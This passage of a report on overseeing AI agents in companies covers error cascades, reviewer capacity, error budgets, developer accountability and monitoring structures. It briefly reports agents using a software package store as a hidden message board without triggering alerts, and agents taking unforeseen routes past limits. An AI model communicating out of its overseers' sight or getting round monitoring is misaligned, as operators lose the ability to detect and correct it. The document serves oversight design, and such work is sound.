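```

The quantity to control is k, the average number of further errors that each error triggers. If k is below 1, a chain of errors dies out. An initial error leads to an average total of two errors, including itself, if k is 0.5, and ten if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite.

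In one of the paper's hypothetical examples of such a chain, an agent that sorts security alerts mistakes a harmless login for one made with stolen credentials and writes this to a shared store. Other agents read the entry and start locking accounts. Thousands of plausible tickets reach the human team, while the dashboards show each agent as healthy. Telukunta and colleagues suggest labelling shared data with its source and an expiry date, and placing automatic cut-offs between groups of agents. They also recommend using different underlying models for critical work, so that the agents don't all make the same mistake.

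### Requisite variety and the four reviewers

The framework's condition for human oversight comes from the Law of Requisite Variety, which W. Ross Ashby set out in the 1950s. Variety is the range of states or behaviours a system can produce, and the law is that a regulator needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances it faces. A thermostat that can only heat, for example, cannot keep a room comfortable in summer.

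Telukunta and colleagues apply the law to people supervising agents:

```
V_human × G ≥ V_agents    (at peak)
```

V_human is the variety that people can handle unaided, and V_agents is the variety of behaviour that needs regulating. G, the amplification gain, is the factor by which tools increase the variety people can handle. This gain can come from software that sorts cases, summarises them or sends people only the exceptions.

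Suppose that each of the invented company's four reviewers can make 140 careful decisions in an eight-hour day, or one about every three and a half minutes. Together they can make 560, against 8,000 consequential actions:

```
G ≥ 8,000 ÷ (4 × 140) = 8,000 ÷ 560 ≈ 14
```

The software would have to settle 93% of the actions without a reviewer, or help the reviewers decide on many at once. The split from Dayos in the previous section would leave 2,400 requests for approval, still more than four times what the reviewers can handle. The condition also has to hold at peak volume. If a sale doubled the day's actions to 16,000, the gain would have to be about 29. In the paper, any shortfall is a reason not to deploy.

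The number of decisions is only a proxy for variety, since 8,000 routine refunds might need just two different responses, while 50 unusual database changes might need 50. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the decisions. Software that approved everything would leave reviewers with nothing to check and protect nobody, so a gain of 14 is useful only if the software's decisions are sound.

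The paper's other statement of the law uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits:

```
H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)
```

H(O) is the variety of the oversight system, H(A) is the variety of the agents' behaviour, and H(A|O) is what remains unpredictable about the agents once the oversight system's state is known. The condition as written is always true, because its right-hand side, H(A) − H(A|O), is the information that the agents and the oversight system share, which can't exceed the information in either one. It becomes a real test only if the company replaces H(A|O) with the amount of unregulated behaviour it will tolerate. If each of Tallam's eight responses, including allowing and refusing, is the right one equally often, the supervisor needs three bits of variety, but a reviewer who can only approve or refuse has at most one bit.

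People can also meet the condition by reducing the variety of the agents' behaviour. An agent may reach a refund by a thousand different routes, but if it cannot pay more than $200, most of those differences no longer affect the company's losses. Telukunta and colleagues claim that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically", which is too strong as a general rule. Whether it fails depends on how much of the agents' behaviour needs a different response, and limits can greatly reduce that amount.

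The problem grows as companies make agents easier to deploy. If the invented company doubled its agents from 200 to 400, the number of actions would also double, but the number of pairs that could interact would roughly quadruple, from 19,900 to 79,800. The better a company gets at releasing agents automatically, the sooner it has more agents than it can oversee, which Telukunta and colleagues call the zero-touch deployment paradox. They want companies to fund automated deployment and oversight from the same budget.

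### An error budget for decisions

The fourth layer adapts a method that software engineers use to keep online services reliable. A team sets a target, such as 99.9% availability, and treats the remaining 0.1% as a budget for failures. CASE applies this to the quality of agents' decisions:

```
error budget = (1 − target success rate) × number of decisions
```

The refund agent makes 40 refund decisions a day, or 1,200 in 30 days. A 99% target gives it an error budget of 12 bad decisions for that period. A bad decision might break company policy, exceed the agent's permitted scope, cost too much or rest on something the model made up.

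The agent's autonomy then depends on how much of the budget is left. The company might let the agent pay refunds of up to $200 on its own while more than six errors remain in the budget, and up to $50 after that. Once the budget is gone, a person would approve every refund. AWS's probation approach also lets a company take autonomy back, but with a budget the rule is already in place when the errors start, so nobody has to notice the problem and decide how to respond.

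The budget counts only the errors that somebody finds. If the company's checks detect half of the bad decisions, the agent will have made about 24 by the time the count reaches 12. Tightening the limits also creates work for people, possibly more than they can handle. If 20 similar agents ran on the same faulty model and exhausted their budgets together, a team that can handle 560 requests a day would receive 800 extra. Like probation, the method provides little evidence about rare actions, and CASE keeps human approval for rare actions with serious consequences.

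### What the three studies found

Telukunta and colleagues tested their claims on public evidence. For the first study, they gathered accounts of agent failures from incident databases, companies' own reports and researchers' disclosures. They included a case if the system planned and used tools over several steps and the account explained how the failure happened. They excluded physical robots and laboratory tests. Of 363 candidates, 62 qualified, and 48 of those dated from 2025 or the first seven months of 2026.

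Each failure received a primary code for the earliest layer at which a working control would have stopped it, and secondary codes for any other layers that contributed. Of the 62 cases, 51 (82%) had at least one secondary code. The paper concludes that most failures cross layers, so a company that works on only one layer will leave gaps.

AI models did the coding, and the first author settled the disagreements. Two differently worded prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 produced similar primary codes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Agreement with GPT-5.6 was lower, at 0.64, mostly because the two models differed on which cases involved an agent. Settling those differences raised the number of cases from 50 to 62. The models agreed far less on secondary codes, sharing on average only 17% of the codes that either assigned to an incident. The 82% figure depends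 on those secondary codes, so it is a rough indication at best.

The primary codes are better evidence for automated supervision. By the study's rule, a well-designed control on the single agent, such as narrow credentials or an automatic cut-off, would have interrupted 52 of the 62 failures. The rule makes that result more likely, because it assigns a failure to the earliest layer that could have stopped it, even if a human check also failed later. The researchers had expected more failures to start among interacting agents or in human oversight, but they report that the data did not support this.

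The second study scored the public documentation of 22 tools for running agents. None fully covered interactions among agents, and only three covered them partly. All seven tools for coordinating agents' work fully covered human oversight, but only one of the nine observability and evaluation tools did, and none of the six guardrail products did. A company that buys guardrails and a monitoring tool may therefore have no good way to pass decisions to people. The study chose tools with enough documentation to score and looked for controls from its own list, so a tool that handled interactions in some other way might have received no credit.

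The third study scored 35 company deployments, using case studies, engineering blogs, conference talks and job advertisements. Each layer received a score from 0 to 1, which the authors combined into an index:

```
index = 0.6 × weakest layer + 0.4 × average of the four layers
```

All 35 scored below 0.25, in the lowest of five bands. Of these, 28 scored 0.25 on three layers and zero on interactions among agents, for an index of 0.075. A plain average would give those 28 a score of 0.19, still in the lowest band, so the weighting does not explain their result. The study's rule for evidence matters more, because it treated anything a company had not disclosed as absent, and companies have good reasons not to publish their security controls. The paper acknowledges that its scores are lower bounds.

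These three studies indicate that public evidence of controls on interactions among agents is scarce, and that a basic control on one agent might have stopped many known failures. This conclusion is narrower than the headline figures suggest. None of the studies compared losses at companies that use the framework with losses at companies that don't.

### Setting goals and limits beforehand

CASE is meant to make human attention go further while agents are running. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) is a philosophical account that proposes moving much of the control to before and after the agent acts. Its example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She loses the benefit of having the agent if she approves each reply, but she may learn of a breach of confidence too late if she only reviews general patterns.

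Baum and colleagues propose that the supervisor first write a "normative agenda" setting out the rules, constraints and values the agent must follow, and the conditions under which it must stop and hand a matter to her. After the agent has done its work, she inspects its logs and its reasons for acting, then revises the agenda for the next round. This division comes from Thomas Sheridan's work on supervising automated machines, which gives the supervisor five tasks: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Monitoring is the hardest to do well for long, because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies. Baum and colleagues therefore put more weight on planning and teaching beforehand, and on learning afterwards.

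The agenda has to be more explicit than instructions to an employee. Employees pick up an organisation's values through training and conversation, and a manager can ask whether they understand why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that companies can't rely on any of this with an agent. They distinguish the immediate reasons for an action from the broader plans and values behind it. A self-driving car may brake and merge correctly but fail to follow its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. A refund agent could keep every refund under $200 and still pay whoever complains most, which is not what the head of customer service wanted.

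Baum and colleagues identify four places where this kind of control can fail, and the refund agent illustrates each. The head of customer service may forget to limit repeated refunds (specification). An engineer may apply the limit to each order when the head meant each customer (translation). The agent may not follow the limit (compliance), or people may fail to read the logs properly (inspection). Where to look for responsibility depends on which failure occurred. The person who set the agenda must still answer for the outcome, even without being at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions.

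This gives "limits set by people" a clearer meaning than a list of permissions does. It is an argument about what control requires and includes no measurements of how well people write such agendas or how often agents follow them. Inspection also takes time, so the company would have to reserve some of its reviewers' 560 daily decisions for it.

### Actions that nobody foresaw

Agents often find routes that nobody expected, which is a serious problem for lists of forbidden actions but less serious for limits on the size of the possible damage. Computer Weekly's *Building security and trust in AI agents* (2025) reports that Royal Hansen, a security vice-president at Google, compared such limits to those on a credit card, which can block transactions above a certain value or volume. If the refund agent can pay out at most $4,000 a day, even a trick that nobody has thought of cannot cost more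 than that per day in refunds.

Emily Choi-Greene, chief executive of ClearlyAI, gave similar advice at the BSides Las Vegas security conference. According to SC Media, she told companies to assume that someone will eventually manipulate the model, and to give each model a narrow task so that a failure does less damage. As IMDA advises, companies can also refuse by default any action the rules don't cover, which can stop actions that nobody foresaw.

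These limits are less effective when an agent combines permitted actions in a harmful way, or when leaking a single file does all the damage. In those cases, supporters rely on software that looks for unusual behaviour. SC Media's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), a commentary by the chief executive of the vendor Above Security, describes a five-stage model for monitoring both employees and agents, which moves from rigid rules towards reasoning about behaviour. Phil Venables, a former CISO of Google Cloud, proposed the model. CASE adds that checks should be stricter when an agent meets unfamiliar input, and that more cases should go to people when the monitoring signals are uncertain. A case that no rule anticipated can then still reach a person.

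Human approval has a similar weakness, because someone has to decide in advance which actions need it. A reviewer may notice something odd that no rule describes, but only if the request reaches them and they can see the steps that led to it.

The reply is weakest when an agent's actions stay within every limit and look ordinary. OpenAI's agents used a software package store as a message board, and Forrester reports that none of the activity triggered an alert. A company can revise its limits after a surprise like that, but only after the first loss. Where that loss could be a live database with no backup, people should set a limit in advance that requires the agent to ask a person before acting.

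## The case for making development teams answerable for their agents

A spending cap can limit the damage an agent does, but a company still needs a person to answer for that damage. Some people argue that this should be the job of the team that uses the agent, while the security team supplies visibility, rules and training. Most of them have coding agents in mind. Software teams already answer for the code they release, and proponents think they should still do so when an agent writes it. The developers would be responsible for checking the agent's work, and the development manager would be accountable for the result.

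Danhieux (2026) argues in *AI Can Write and Review Code* that AI can assist with the work but cannot take responsibility for it. Danhieux runs Secure Code Warrior, which trains developers to write secure code. If an engineer can't explain why code is secure, Danhieux says, the company has already lost a layer of control.

### Why the team should answer

The development team usually knows most about what the code is for. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Leaders Can Safeguard Against Vibe Coding Security Risks*, Mackenzie Jackson of Aikido Security, a vendor, expects better coding tools to remove many of today's flaws but thinks flaws in business logic will be harder to fix. Code with a business-logic flaw may run without errors and pass its tests, yet allow something the business forbids, such as a second refund on the same order. The refunds team knows that rule, but a security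 analyst who covers every team would have to ask about it.

The team also decides how carefully to check its agent. Suppose an extra hour of review costs the refunds team $80 and removes a 1% chance of a $50,000 loss. That hour saves the company $500 on average. But if another department would take the loss and the blame, the review only costs the team $80 and delays its release. Making the team answer for the loss gives the people best placed to prevent it a reason to do so.

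A security department that tries to control every use of AI may end up seeing less of it. "I cannot be the blocker," said Hrvoje Englman, CISO of the IT services company Span, who expects people to find ways around a block. In Help Net Security's *The CISO selling confidence in a market full of breach headlines* (2026), he describes engineers who build agents to automate parts of their own jobs. When an engineer leaves, the agents keep running, and the company may have no record of what they do. That is a good reason to hold the whole team answerable for the agents, since the team remains.

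### Who does what

Danhieux's *Observe and Secure the ADLC* (2026) proposes a four-point framework for security leaders and development teams. The ADLC, or "agentic development lifecycle", is the process of making software with agents.

1. Developers get clear rules for using AI coding tools. Secure Code Warrior publishes a free set covering common problems such as weak login procedures and injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into data.
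2. The company chooses AI tools for their security. Developers use them to work out how someone might attack a design, as well as to write code.
3. Security leaders can see which AI tools and MCP connections developers use, and which commits (saved sets of code changes) agents made. They compare this with each developer's skill in secure coding.
4. Developers get practical training. The company then looks at their commits to see whether they apply it, especially when checking an AI tool's work.

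Secure Code Warrior sells the training it recommends, and its Trust Agent product does the tracking. Danhieux claims that developers and managers who follow the framework can improve the quality and security of their code tenfold, but gives no supporting data. The framework is still a clear statement of the position, and a company could follow it with other products.

It leaves open which manager does some of the work. Read together with the other accounts in this section, it suggests roughly this division:

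| Task | CISO and security team | Development manager and team |
|---|---|---|
| Approve tools | Test coding agents and keep the approved list | Choose from the list and request additions |
| Track agents' commits | Set the labelling rule and search across teams | Make sure each commit carries a label |
| Review changes | Set automatic checks; review unusual or high-risk designs | Review changes before release |
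| Fix flaws | Set deadlines and confirm that fixes work | Fix flaws in the team's code, whoever or whatever wrote it |
| Train developers | Provide training and set the required standard | Give people time to train and restrict agent use until they meet the standard |
| Grant exceptions | Decide and record the reason | Make the case for releasing with a known flaw |

Rob Chapman of ArmorCode, another security vendor, also leaves exceptions to people. In Help Net Security's *Automation, AI agents or people?* (2026), Chapman assigns routine, low-risk findings to automation and deeper investigation to agents. People decide which risks to accept. They also look for cases that automation or agents could handle next time, so they can focus on new problems.

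Test results support giving the security team control of the tool list. Wysopal, who works for Veracode, a seller of code-testing software, reports in *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap* that AI models avoided introducing a known vulnerability in 56% of coding tasks on average. The best of the 11 models passed 68% of the tasks, and six scored between 50% and 53%. Switching from a 50% model to the best one would reduce the flawed results from 50 in 100 to 32, so reviewers would still have many to find. Models passed 87% of the tests for insecure cryptography but only 12% of those for log injection, in which an attacker plants false entries in a system's records.

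Controls also need to be more or less strict depending on how independently the agents work. In June 2026, Secure Code Warrior introduced a model with three phases (AI-Assisted, AI Native and Agentic), each with its own training and controls, according to Help Net Security's *New Secure Code Warrior framework helps CISOs govern AI-driven software development* (2026). A team whose agents commit code on their own would therefore face tighter rules than one whose developers accept suggestions line by line.

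### Labelling agents' code and signing it off

The security team can't track agents' commits unless it can tell them from people's. If an agent uses a developer's login, its commits look like the developer's own. GitLab (2026), which sells software for storing, testing and releasing code, recommends giving agents their own identity instead of a developer's access token. In the invented company, the label on a commit might read:

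```
commit          7c41e9
written by      coding-agent-31
model           model-a, August version
instructed by   (work address of the developer)
request         482: stop double refunds
reviewed by     (work address of a second developer)
```

If a model version turned out to produce a particular flaw, the security team could use these labels to find every commit that version wrote. The labels would also show which teams rely most on agents and may need more training.

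In *The Agentic SDLC* (software development lifecycle), a paper published by the US insurer GEICO, Anderson (2026) goes further and proposes that each application carry a list of the agents, models and tool settings used to make it. Anderson cites a survey by the vendor Cycode in which every company had AI-generated code in production, but 81% of security teams lacked visibility into it.

Labeling AI-written code doesn't capture all of an agent's influence. After outages on its retail site in March 2026, Amazon said that only one incident involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its systems for letting the engineering team's error spread too far. A label for AI-written code would not have flagged the incident. If a team answers for everything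 it releases, the company can tell who must fix a problem without first working out how much the AI contributed.

Sign-off rules need similar care. AWS attributed a December 2025 incident that affected its Cost Explorer service to an engineer's overly broad permissions. It said it had since moved to ensure "mandatory peer review for production access", according to The Stack. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that there had been two recent outages related to AI errors, and that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervening.

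The Stack points out that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer. An agent is formally the author of its own commits, so if a rule only stops authors from approving their own work, the developer who instructed the agent could approve the result. A better rule would treat that developer as an author too, so that someone else has to review the change.

### GEICO's case for continuous checks

Many companies check security at fixed points in a project, known as gates, where a specialist might review the design, then the code, then the finished product. Anderson argues that this is too slow for coding agents, which can revise software hundreds of times a day. Anderson cites a 2025 study in which critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds of AI revision without security checks, and would therefore require a check at least every five rounds when several agents work together.

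The proposed checks have three layers. In the first, an agent can look up the company's security requirements through MCP while it writes code, and test the code against them before committing it. The second is the existing automated gates, which remain as an audit and a safety net, partly because AI tools miss flaws. In one study that Anderson cites, an AI filter that removed 93% of a scanner's false alarms also hid 22% of the real vulnerabilities. The third layer monitors how agents behave once they are running.

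The security team's work would also change under the proposal in GEICO's paper. The company would end the manual reviews of possible attacks that take place before coding starts, and the series of handovers between security specialists. Software would review standard designs, while people would review new kinds of design and high-risk exceptions, and would still authorise releases and grant exceptions. The company would register each coding agent with its own permissions and an expiry date. The security team would review changes to the files that instruct agents, because an attacker who alters one can corrupt everything the agent writes.

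Some of the evidence is too weak to support the argument. Anderson cites a vendor's finding that developers dismiss 65% of the issues AI flags in code review, and concludes that review no longer works as a control. But the paper also cites a test in which 64% of a code scanner's warnings were false alarms. If the AI reviewers were about as unreliable, developers could have dismissed 65% of the issues and been right almost every time. The paper is a proposal and reports no results from GEICO's own teams.

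The argument is more convincing about code that nobody checks. Researchers found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities in 5,600 public applications that people had built by prompting AI. According to Anderson, these applications had never been through any security process, so the findings are weak evidence about whether existing security tools work. But they suggest that a company should first make sure all its code gets some check, including code an agent writes overnight.

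### GitLab's measure of success

GitLab's security chief also wants controls built into the path from plan to production, but puts more emphasis on how to measure the result. *Securing the software factory at machine speed* (2026) recommends measuring the time from detecting a flaw to verifying its fix, instead of counting scans, tickets or reviews. The number of reports GitLab receives helps explain this recommendation. Its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, received just over 3,600 reports in 90 days, or about 40 a day. That is ten times the average rate in 2024, although not every report describes a real flaw.

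This measure suits work that two departments share, because it keeps counting time after one hands a problem to the other. Suppose the invented company takes 40 days to fix a flaw, with 15 days spent finding the team that owns the code, 10 writing the fix, and 15 reviewing, testing and releasing it. A coding agent that writes the fix in minutes would cut the total to about 30 days. A reliable record of which team owns the code would save up to another 15 days without any AI.

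The measure covers only the flaws a company detects, so a team could look better by scanning less. An average of completed fixes leaves out flaws that are still open, so the company should also report how long those have been open. GitLab's *Security at machine speed. Control at every step* (2026) cites Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which put the median time to fix flaws that attackers are known to exploit at 43 days, up from 32 the year before.

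The two accounts differ on who should review an agent's fix. Anderson expects security teams to review fixes proposed by agents instead of repairing flaws by hand. In GitLab's system, developers review the fixes in a merge request, a proposal to change the shared code. That fits team ownership better, since the reviewers will have to maintain the code. It also suits GitLab's business, since the company sells the software used for the review.

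### One change from request to production

The invented company's head of customer service asks the refunds team to stop the refund agent paying twice when its order lookup is out of date. If the team writes the change with Claude Code and manages it in GitLab, it might go through these steps:

| Step | Tool | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Request | GitLab issue tracker | The head of customer service makes the request; the development manager assigns it |
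| Write | Claude Code, from the approved list | A developer instructs the agent and reads its code |
| Check | GitLab's security scans | The security team set the rules in advance |
| Fix | GitLab Duo, GitLab's own agent | The developer reviews the proposed fix |
| Review | GitLab merge request | A second developer on the refunds team reviews the whole change |
| Release | GitLab's release pipeline | The development manager authorises the release |
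| Monitor | Central telemetry store | The refunds team handles faults; security operations staff handle alerts |

Claude Code writes a check that searches the live payment records for an earlier refund before the agent pays. The new code also copies the customer's message straight into the log, which the scan flags as a log injection risk. GitLab Duo proposes a fix and reruns the scans, and the change passes.

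The second developer then finds a flaw the scans missed. A customer might ask for the same refund by phone and by chat at the same time, which would start two tasks. Both would search for an earlier refund, find none, and pay. Anderson lists such timing flaws among those that static analysis, which examines code without running it, fundamentally misses. The developer spots this one because the team knows impatient customers use both channels. Claude Code rewrites the check so that the first task locks the order while it works, and the change goes through the scans and the review again.

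The development manager can now authorise the release but can't switch off the scans. GitLab describes central policies that stop whoever wrote a change, person or agent, from waiving its controls. In the invented company, a manager who wanted to release the change with a known flaw would have to ask the CISO for an exception. If the new code still pays a customer twice, its label identifies the refunds team, which has to repair it.

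### Rewards for speed and gaps in skill

Critics object that companies reward developers for speed and that many developers lack security skills, and there is evidence for both concerns. Wysopal warns that developers under deadline pressure may accept code without fully understanding how it behaves. ITPro's *AI-generated code is fast becoming the biggest enterprise security risk* cites a survey by Sonar, a code-checking vendor, in which nearly half of developers failed to check AI-generated code. Flaws are also reaching released software. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Georgia Tech researchers traced at least 35 vulnerabilities disclosed in March 2026 to AI-generated code, up from six in January.

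Companies can change what they reward. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon has revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use. The guidance also tells employees to recognise when AI doesn't help, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). That gives engineers less reason to use AI for show, but it may not make them more careful about security, because customers notice a new feature sooner than a hidden flaw. A company could address this more directly by including serious flaws found after release, and the time taken to fix them, in each development manager's performance review.

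A company can make a development team answerable for its agents without trusting it with every decision. The security team can require scans that developers cannot bypass and hold a change until someone qualified has reviewed it. The most destructive actions would still need two approvers, one of them from outside the development team.

Training is meant to close the skills gap. According to ITPro, a survey by Black Duck, another security vendor, found that companies are replacing courses that last several days with short guidance inside developers' tools. The invented company could require developers to show that they can find planted flaws in agent-written code before letting them use coding agents on payment software. Unlike a certificate for attending a course, that would test the skill they need as reviewers.

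Supporters of team ownership disagree about how much training can achieve. In announcing its three-phase model, Secure Code Warrior said the answer "isn't more AI catching AI mistakes" and recommended teaching developers to use AI correctly from the start, according to Help Net Security. Anderson and GitLab want agents to find and repair many of the flaws and people to review the results. Secure Code Warrior and GitLab each favour the remedy they sell. A company has reason to use both, since automated scans can catch familiar coding errors on every change, while developers are more likely to notice code that breaks a business rule.

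Some agent-written code comes from people outside any development team. Danhieux counts product managers who build prototypes and data analysts who automate scripts among today's "developers", but these people may have no development manager to answer for their code. The company could require a development team to adopt such code before it reaches a live system, and let the team refuse anything its members can't explain. But adoption would take time, and if it took too long, people might not tell the company about their agents, as Englman warns.

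## Organisational structures proposed for continuous monitoring

A development team can be accountable for its agents without monitoring them around the clock. For continuous monitoring, a company also needs people to keep an inventory of agents, receive telemetry, triage alerts (decide which need action first), have the authority to stop agents, and check that the monitoring works. A security non-profit, a cloud provider and a consultancy have proposed four ways to divide these jobs.

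### A central team or centre of excellence

In the simplest structure, one team oversees every agent in the company. It may be part of the CISO's department, or it may be a centre of excellence, which draws specialists from several departments to set common rules and share what works.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, proposed a centre of excellence in October 2024. Its *LLM and Generative AI Security Center of Excellence Guide* is for CISOs' teams and leaders from other departments. The centre would bring together security, legal, data science and operations staff with the people who use the tools. In announcing the guide, OWASP (2024) said it would help companies develop and enforce security policies, educate staff and deploy generative AI securely. People with other full-time jobs can do that work in meetings,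 but they can't take turns answering alerts, so a company with such a centre still needs security operations staff.

The guide covers generative AI in general. OWASP has since published a maturity model for companies that use agents. It presented the model in June 2026 as a way to close the gap between the agents a company deploys and the governance those agents need, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

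Microsoft runs a version of the central structure for its own staff, which it describes in *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*. Microsoft sells many of the tools it describes there. Its IT organisation, Microsoft Digital, reviews agents, sets rules according to risk and keeps an inventory. A separate AI centre of excellence helps teams think through what to build. Microsoft steers less technical employees to tools whose agents only retrieve information, while software engineers can build agents that act. It also puts every remote MCP server behind a company gateway, so the central team can check connections in one place, regardless of who built the agent.

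A central team can compare agents that would otherwise have separate overseers. A large company often runs dozens of software platforms with several agents on each, according to the consultancy BCG, and managing them platform by platform duplicates work and increases cyber risk. If an agent on one platform reads a customer file and an agent on another sends it out, only someone with records from both platforms can connect the two events.

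The central team's weakness is that it knows less about each agent's purpose than the department that uses it. Forrester's *CISOs Have Plenty Of Work To Do In An AI-Driven Future* advises CISOs to map how important services work from end to end, because otherwise they can't design suitable guardrails for agents. Mapping takes time, and the map needs updating whenever a department changes how it works.

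### A federated structure

In a federated structure, business teams oversee their own agents within company-wide limits. Many central teams already share some of the work this way. Microsoft's *Pillar 5*, guidance on how organisations mature in their use of AI, describes a central team or centre of excellence that supplies standards for other teams to carry out.

AWS's *Managing AI agent sprawl across business units* gives the most detailed division of duties of the four proposals. A central AI Governance Council sets the standards and keeps the agent inventory, which AWS calls the registry. Each business unit builds and runs its own agents and appoints an Agent Governance Lead, who sits on the council and is accountable for the unit's compliance.

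AWS is trying to solve what it calls agent sprawl. Two units may build the same purchasing agent without knowing it, or one unit's agent may act on old data from a system that another unit's agent has just changed. Teams build agents without permission when approval is slow, so AWS wants the approved route to be the faster one. An agent that works only within one unit can go live without the council's review, but it still needs a registry entry and a documented owner.

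An agent needs central review if it can modify data outside its unit, or if its failure could affect another unit or someone outside the company. A team in a hurry might wrongly exempt an agent that only reads another department's data, because it modifies nothing and the team may not think of a leak as a "failure". AWS's accompanying criteria are safer because they send any agent that accesses data across units to the council.

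AWS also sorts agents into four tiers, from personal assistants to systems that affect customers or physical safety, and adds that the amount of governance should depend on two things:

```
governance needed = blast radius × degree of autonomy
```

Blast radius means how far the damage from a failure could spread. AWS gives no scale, but suppose a company scores blast radius and autonomy from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. An agent that stays within one unit (2) but acts almost entirely on its own (5) scores 10. An agent that reaches several units (4) but asks permission for most steps (2) scores 8. The first agent therefore needs closer oversight despite its smaller reach. A company that looked only at which systems each agent can access would miss this.

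The council runs the shared monitoring platform and looks for anomalies across the company. Each governance lead monitors their unit's agents, investigates its incidents and passes anything that crosses a boundary to the council. The council holds an "enterprise kill switch" for risks to the whole company. It also audits the whole company, so it would be checking a monitoring system it runs itself.

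AWS treats central control as temporary. A business unit might earn more independence after going two quarters without a critical incident, registering more than 90% of its agents, and meeting other conditions such as tracking each agent's costs. These thresholds are weaker than they look. Two clean quarters are consistent with a true rate of up to about six critical incidents a year, by the same statistics as the 3/n rule for error rates. If every unit in the invented company just passed the registration test, almost 20 of its 200 agents could still be missing from the inventory. The company also can't calculate the percentage until it has found the unregistered agents.

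Critics doubt that central limits are enough if nobody can see whether teams follow them. Arthur, which sells monitoring software, warns that a company whose application teams govern their agents without a shared system gets "controls everywhere and visibility nowhere". Public Spectrum's *Your operating model is producing a false sense of AI governance* argues that a federated structure without central monitoring behaves like one with no central control.

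The Australian consultancy Mantel Group goes further and says that centralised, decentralised and hub-and-spoke structures all fail because nobody designed them for autonomous agents. It recommends setting central guardrails, letting other teams design workflows and making sure the centre can see every deployment. AWS proposes something similar, so the disagreement is mainly about whether companies carry out the monitoring they plan.

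### A cross-functional council with written decision rights

An agent's risks can fall on several departments. Deloitte argues that no single function can manage all of them, and that a company should write down who decides what. Decisions about AI already pass through business units, technology leaders and governance councils. Deloitte would give each significant use of AI a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner, with one accountable owner for the outcome. The CISO would help set the security controls and escalation rules but would not own business results by default.

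The central document is a decision-rights map, which states who can approve an agent, who can pause or restrict it, whom they must consult and whom they must inform. Suppose the invented company's sales department has an agent that prepares a forecast overnight. Its map might look like this:

| Decision | Who decides | Consulted first | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the agent into use | Head of sales | Development manager, security, privacy | Internal audit |
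| Pause the agent | Security analyst on duty | Nobody | Head of sales, development manager |
| Restart it | Head of sales | Security, development manager | Any department affected |
| Let it read payroll data | Head of human resources | CISO, privacy | Head of sales |

The analyst can pause the agent without consulting anyone, because a pause is urgent and easy to reverse. The agent's owner has to consult others before restarting it. Deloitte also wants companies to decide in advance which events should pause an agent automatically, so that some pauses don't depend on a person being available.

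To check whether these arrangements work, Deloitte suggests tracking measures such as the share of agents that have an owner, the share that have no more access than they need, and the time it takes to revoke an agent's access. It also recommends rehearsing events such as a prompt-injection attack or an unauthorised action by an agent, and considers the security function well placed to run these tests. If the security team also runs the monitoring, someone else should choose at least some of the scenarios, because the team may otherwise test only the failures it already knows how to detect.

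Between December 2025 and February 2026, Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Of these, 49% said their organisation had a CISO, up from 31% in 2023. The share without a CISO matters because every structure in this section assumes that someone senior runs security.

Only 11% of the leaders named legal, compliance and risk as critical to achieving their objectives, both now and in two years. Deloitte warns that leaving these functions out could make companies less prepared for risks from suppliers. The question was about achieving objectives, so the 11% figure does not show how many companies exclude their lawyers from decisions about agents. Deloitte advises companies on AI governance, so it has an interest in finding gaps.

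In the same survey, 63% of leaders said they had become more reliant on vendors over the past year. This complicates the map, because a company may have the right to pause an agent that a vendor runs but be unable to do so without calling the vendor. The map for such an agent should include the vendor's emergency contact, and the company should test that somebody answers.

### Separate lines for operation, risk control and audit

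Banks and other large organisations often divide risk management into three "lines of defence". The first line is the business and technology teams that run a process. The second sets risk requirements and checks that the first follows them, and the third is internal audit. Deloitte's *The Role of Assurance in an Agentic Ecosystem* applies this structure to AI agents. Assurance here means independent checking that gives a board or regulator reason to trust a company's controls.

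In this proposal, the first line increasingly designs and runs its own controls, supported by software that monitors agents continuously. The second and third lines, together with outside assurance firms, do less technical testing. Instead, they check whether the first line has set up suitable guardrails, whether its telemetry is complete and reliable, and whether its monitoring covers the right risks.

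Deloitte argues that periodic checks give too little confidence when agents make thousands of decisions a day. Written descriptions go out of date, and interviews with staff become weaker evidence of what agents do. Under what Deloitte calls continuous assurance, auditors would rely mainly on telemetry, including prompts, tool calls, escalations and human interventions. People would still interpret regulations, own the systems and decide whether to accept high risks.

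Checking whether telemetry is complete requires evidence from outside the monitoring system. An auditor could compare a company's traces with its model provider's bill. If the provider charged for 640,000 model calls in a day and the telemetry store held records of only 600,000, 40,000 calls went unrecorded. The auditor could trace them to a particular account and perhaps to an agent missing from the inventory. The security team could run the same comparison, but it has more reason than an auditor to explain away a gap.

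In *Assurance Never Sleeps*, Abe reports from conversations with Australian security leaders that the industry has not agreed on who should own continuous monitoring or what it costs. Abe works for an events company and does not say how many people were interviewed, so the article shows that some leaders are uncertain but not how common this is. Deloitte, which sells assurance, says automation changes where assurance is useful rather than reducing demand for it. Its argument for independent checks holds whether a company hires Deloitte or uses its own auditors.

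### How the structures compare

The table applies the four proposals to the five jobs. Italics mark inferences from how a structure works.

| Job | Central team | Federated | Council with decision rights | Separate lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent inventory | Central team | Central council, with entries from each business unit | *Security team, with entries from each agent's owner* | *Business and technology teams* |
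| Receive telemetry | Central team | Shared central platform, with a view for each unit | *Security team* | Business and technology teams |
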